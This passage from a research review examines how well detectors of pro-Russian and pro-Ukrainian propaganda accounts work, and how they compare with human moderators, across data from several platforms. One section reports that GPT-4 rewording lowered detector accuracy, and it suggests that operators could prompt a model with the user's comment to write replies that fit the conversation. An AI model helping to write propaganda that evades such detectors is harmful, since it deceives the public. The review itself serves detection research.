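Analyzing a reply together with the message that triggered it can expose a reply that doesn't fit the conversation. In one example, a user asks sarcastically what Putin's birthday has to do with the subject, and a propaganda account responds with sincere birthday wishes. The same wishes would be normal under a message congratulating Putin, but a detector that processes only the reply must give them the same score in both places. The ensemble doesn't solve this, because each of its two detectors scores one message without access to the other. Only the joined vectors let the network learn that a particular reply is odd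 after a particular trigger.

An operator can't edit what other users write, so a reply paired with the message it answers should be harder to manipulate than the reply alone. But operators choose which messages to answer, which still gives them some control over that half of the pair.

### Results

The researchers trained the detectors on messages from the first half of the two-month period and tested them on the second half, with equal numbers of propaganda and ordinary messages. They also looked at five topics that were new in the second half, and at a separate pro-Ukrainian network.

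| Detector | Later messages | New topics | Pro-Ukrainian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen features | 83.8% | 88.6% | 80.6% |
| Trigger alone | 79.0% | 41.3% | 54.0% |
| Reply alone | 96.8% | 89.4% | 81.2% |
| Ensemble of the two | 96.5% | 77.5% | 73.4% |
| Trigger and reply joined | 97.4% | 93.0% | 88.8% |
| Human moderators | 86.0% | 81.2% | not measured |

(The paper's abstract gives the best result as 97.6%.)

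The features were message length, posting time, the delay before the reply, and counts of words, links, emojis, exclamation marks and question marks. Kireev and colleagues tried six classifiers on these features and reported the best, XGBoost, which uses boosted decision trees. They left out n-grams, arguing that embeddings generalise them. That is a weak reason, since n-grams had beaten BERT in the PAN contest and would suit accounts that repeatedly post the same sentences. Even matching messages against a list of known propaganda texts might have worked well.

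Repetition probably helped the embeddings too. The network's messages, including years of older ones, contain only about 60,000 different texts, so at least 18,000 of the 78,370 messages in the two-month sample are repeats. The researchers don't mention removing texts from the test set that also appeared in training. Overlap between accounts is less of a concern here than in many of the Twitter studies, because most of these accounts disappeared within a day.

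New topics are a better test of whether the detectors had learned more than particular texts, but the scores in that column seem to count only propaganda messages. The feature-based detector scored 1.2% on one topic, which would be nearly impossible if half the messages were ordinary. If only propaganda counts, a detector that flagged everything would score 100%, so the column can't be compared directly with the first one. The 93.0% average also depends heavily on the conflict between Armenia and Azerbaijan, because the pair detector caught a below-average share of messages on the other four topics: 60.0% on road building, 77.5% on alcohol, 88.8% on Israel and Palestine, and 91.5% for birthday wishes to Putin.

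Results for individual topics show where the trigger helps:

| Topic | Features | Reply alone | Trigger and reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 1.2% | 69.5% | 89.9% |
| Holidays | 63.0% | 40.7% | 77.7% |
| Alcohol | 23.3% | 64.1% | 77.5% |
| Cryptocurrency | 11.8% | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| Road building | 74.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |

Anyone might write "Happy New Year!", so a holiday greeting is suspicious only when it appears in the wrong place. The pair detector caught nearly twice as many of these greetings as the reply detector. The feature-based classifier relied mainly on length, because propaganda messages are usually longer than ordinary ones, and it failed on topics where the propaganda was short.

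### The pro-Ukrainian network

Some of the detector's apparent false alarms were pro-Ukrainian propaganda. Kireev and colleagues searched again for repeated texts and found 53 pro-Ukrainian accounts with about 2,700 messages. These accounts had no texts in common with the pro-Russian ones. They hid their usernames and were active for a day or two, then silent for weeks.

On this network, the pair detector still beat the feature-based classifier by 8.2 points, but the reply detector's lead shrank from 13.0 points to 0.6. The reply detector therefore seems to have learned mostly patterns specific to one operator's messages, while the mismatch between trigger and reply carried over better. The 88.8% may somewhat overstate performance, because the researchers found the network through messages that a detector had already flagged.

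The study did not test on channels left out of training. Accounts in both networks wrote for Russian-speaking readers about the same war and reused texts, so the results provide little evidence about detecting a campaign in another language or one that never reuses texts.

### Human moderators

The researchers measured moderators' performance by how much of the propaganda had disappeared from the channels. The 86.0% figure covers only the three channels that deleted propaganda most aggressively. Across the eight channels with figures, removal rates ranged from 20% to 95%. Together, these rates imply that moderators removed about 60% of the propaganda in those channels.

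The moderators' figure is recall, although the paper calls it precision, whereas the detector's accuracy also counts its mistakes on ordinary messages, which nobody could count for the moderators. Moderators could also delete all of an account's messages after banning it, so they didn't have to recognise each one. They may also have deleted comments for reasons other than politics. RT, a Russian state broadcaster, had the highest removal rate, deleting 94.7% of these pro-Russian comments from its channel, perhaps as spam.

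False alarms would be a problem in practice. If the detector made errors at the same rate on both kinds of message, in 1,000 typical messages it would flag about 18 from propaganda accounts and 26 from ordinary users. Waiting for a second or third flagged message from the same account would probably remove many of these false alarms, but the researchers tested only single messages. The detector and the moderators made largely different mistakes, so having the detector suggest messages for moderators to review might work better than either alone.

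### When operators vary their wording

Kireev and colleagues tested two ways of evading the detectors on 1,000 messages. Removing the triggers lowered the pair detector's accuracy from 98.2% to 94.0%. Having GPT-4 make the messages shorter and more informal lowered the pair detector's accuracy to 95.7% and the reply detector's from 97.2% to 92.8%.

This result is encouraging, but the test was not hard, because GPT-4 received only the propaganda text and not the user comment that triggered each reply. The reworded replies therefore fitted the conversation no better than the originals. An operator could instead give the model the user's comment and ask for a reply to it.

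DFRLab's *Digital occupation* (2025) describes a network of 3,634 automated accounts that posted pro-Russian comments aimed at people in occupied parts of Ukraine between January 2024 and April 2025. Euromaidan Press' *Digital occupation* reports that AI generated more than 316,000 of these comments and adapted them to each conversation. A search for repeated texts would miss many such accounts, and a detector that looks for mismatches between replies and their conversations would have less to detect.

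Some of the mismatch may remain. dev.ua's *Russian bot farms use AI to pretend to be humans* reports that the bots sometimes malfunction, for instance by blaming Moldovan president Maia Sandu for bad weather. Text models can also recognise some replies that do fit, as XLM-RoBERTa did with the imitations that Trokhymovych and colleagues generated for Telegram chats. But Kireev and colleagues' detection tests end in October 2023, before this network's comments begin.

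### Russian trolls on Twitter and Reddit

Tian and Rizoiu (2026) make a stricter comparison in *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations*. They trained detectors on the Internet Research Agency's Twitter accounts and tested them on 96 of its Reddit accounts, without any Reddit training data. People ran many of these accounts, so the task is detecting trolls rather than bots. The table shows AUC.

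| Detector | Evidence | Twitter | Twitter to Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | hand-chosen features, mostly of content | not listed | 0.743 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned | text | 0.989 | 0.764 |
| MPNet, frozen | text | 0.988 | 0.812 |
| Timing and action profile | when accounts post, and whether they post, reply or repost | 0.999 | 0.938 |

XLM-RoBERTa's lead of 0.021 over the random forest is smaller than the sampling error expected with so few accounts. The frozen model did better than the fine-tuned one on Reddit, although they were equal on Twitter. They are different models, so freezing may not be the reason, but the result fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuning can hurt performance on unfamiliar data.

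Hand-chosen timing features did far better than any text model. Posting hours alone gave an AUC of up to 0.924, because the agency's staff kept Moscow office hours on both platforms while changing their topics and personas. Timing is not yet a finished detector, because a threshold chosen on Reddit flagged 99% of ordinary Twitter accounts and many legitimate organisations also keep office hours.

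*Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) compared text with behaviour on Reddit alone, using 99 of the agency's accounts and equally active ordinary users. A random forest that used only how often each account took six kinds of action in twelve situations had a macro-F1 of 93.9%. A classifier on vectors from ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, reached 91.2%. After only three actions, the random forest scored 91.4% and the ModernBERT classifier 74.2%. The gap was much wider at that stage because trolls often began by starting several threads, while new users usually replied to existing ones.

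The text model was at a disadvantage, however, because Schneider and colleagues kept ModernBERT frozen but used the vector of its classification marker, which Devlin and colleagues had warned against. The behavioural model's lead also disappeared in a simulation of hijacked accounts, where half of each account's history came from an ordinary user. It scored 86.1% and the text model scored 86.6%.

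Two other recent studies do not settle whether language models outperform feature-based classifiers. *X-Troll* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added knowledge of propaganda techniques to language models and reached an F1 of 0.717 with five labelled examples, against 0.689 for an earlier BERT-based system, but it included comparisons only with other language models. *Cross-National Information Attacks* (2026), a study of trolls in Korea, combined evidence from text and behaviour in 24 features for 151 users. The most influential features were how often a user followed known trolls and, second, how often users repeated their own posts.
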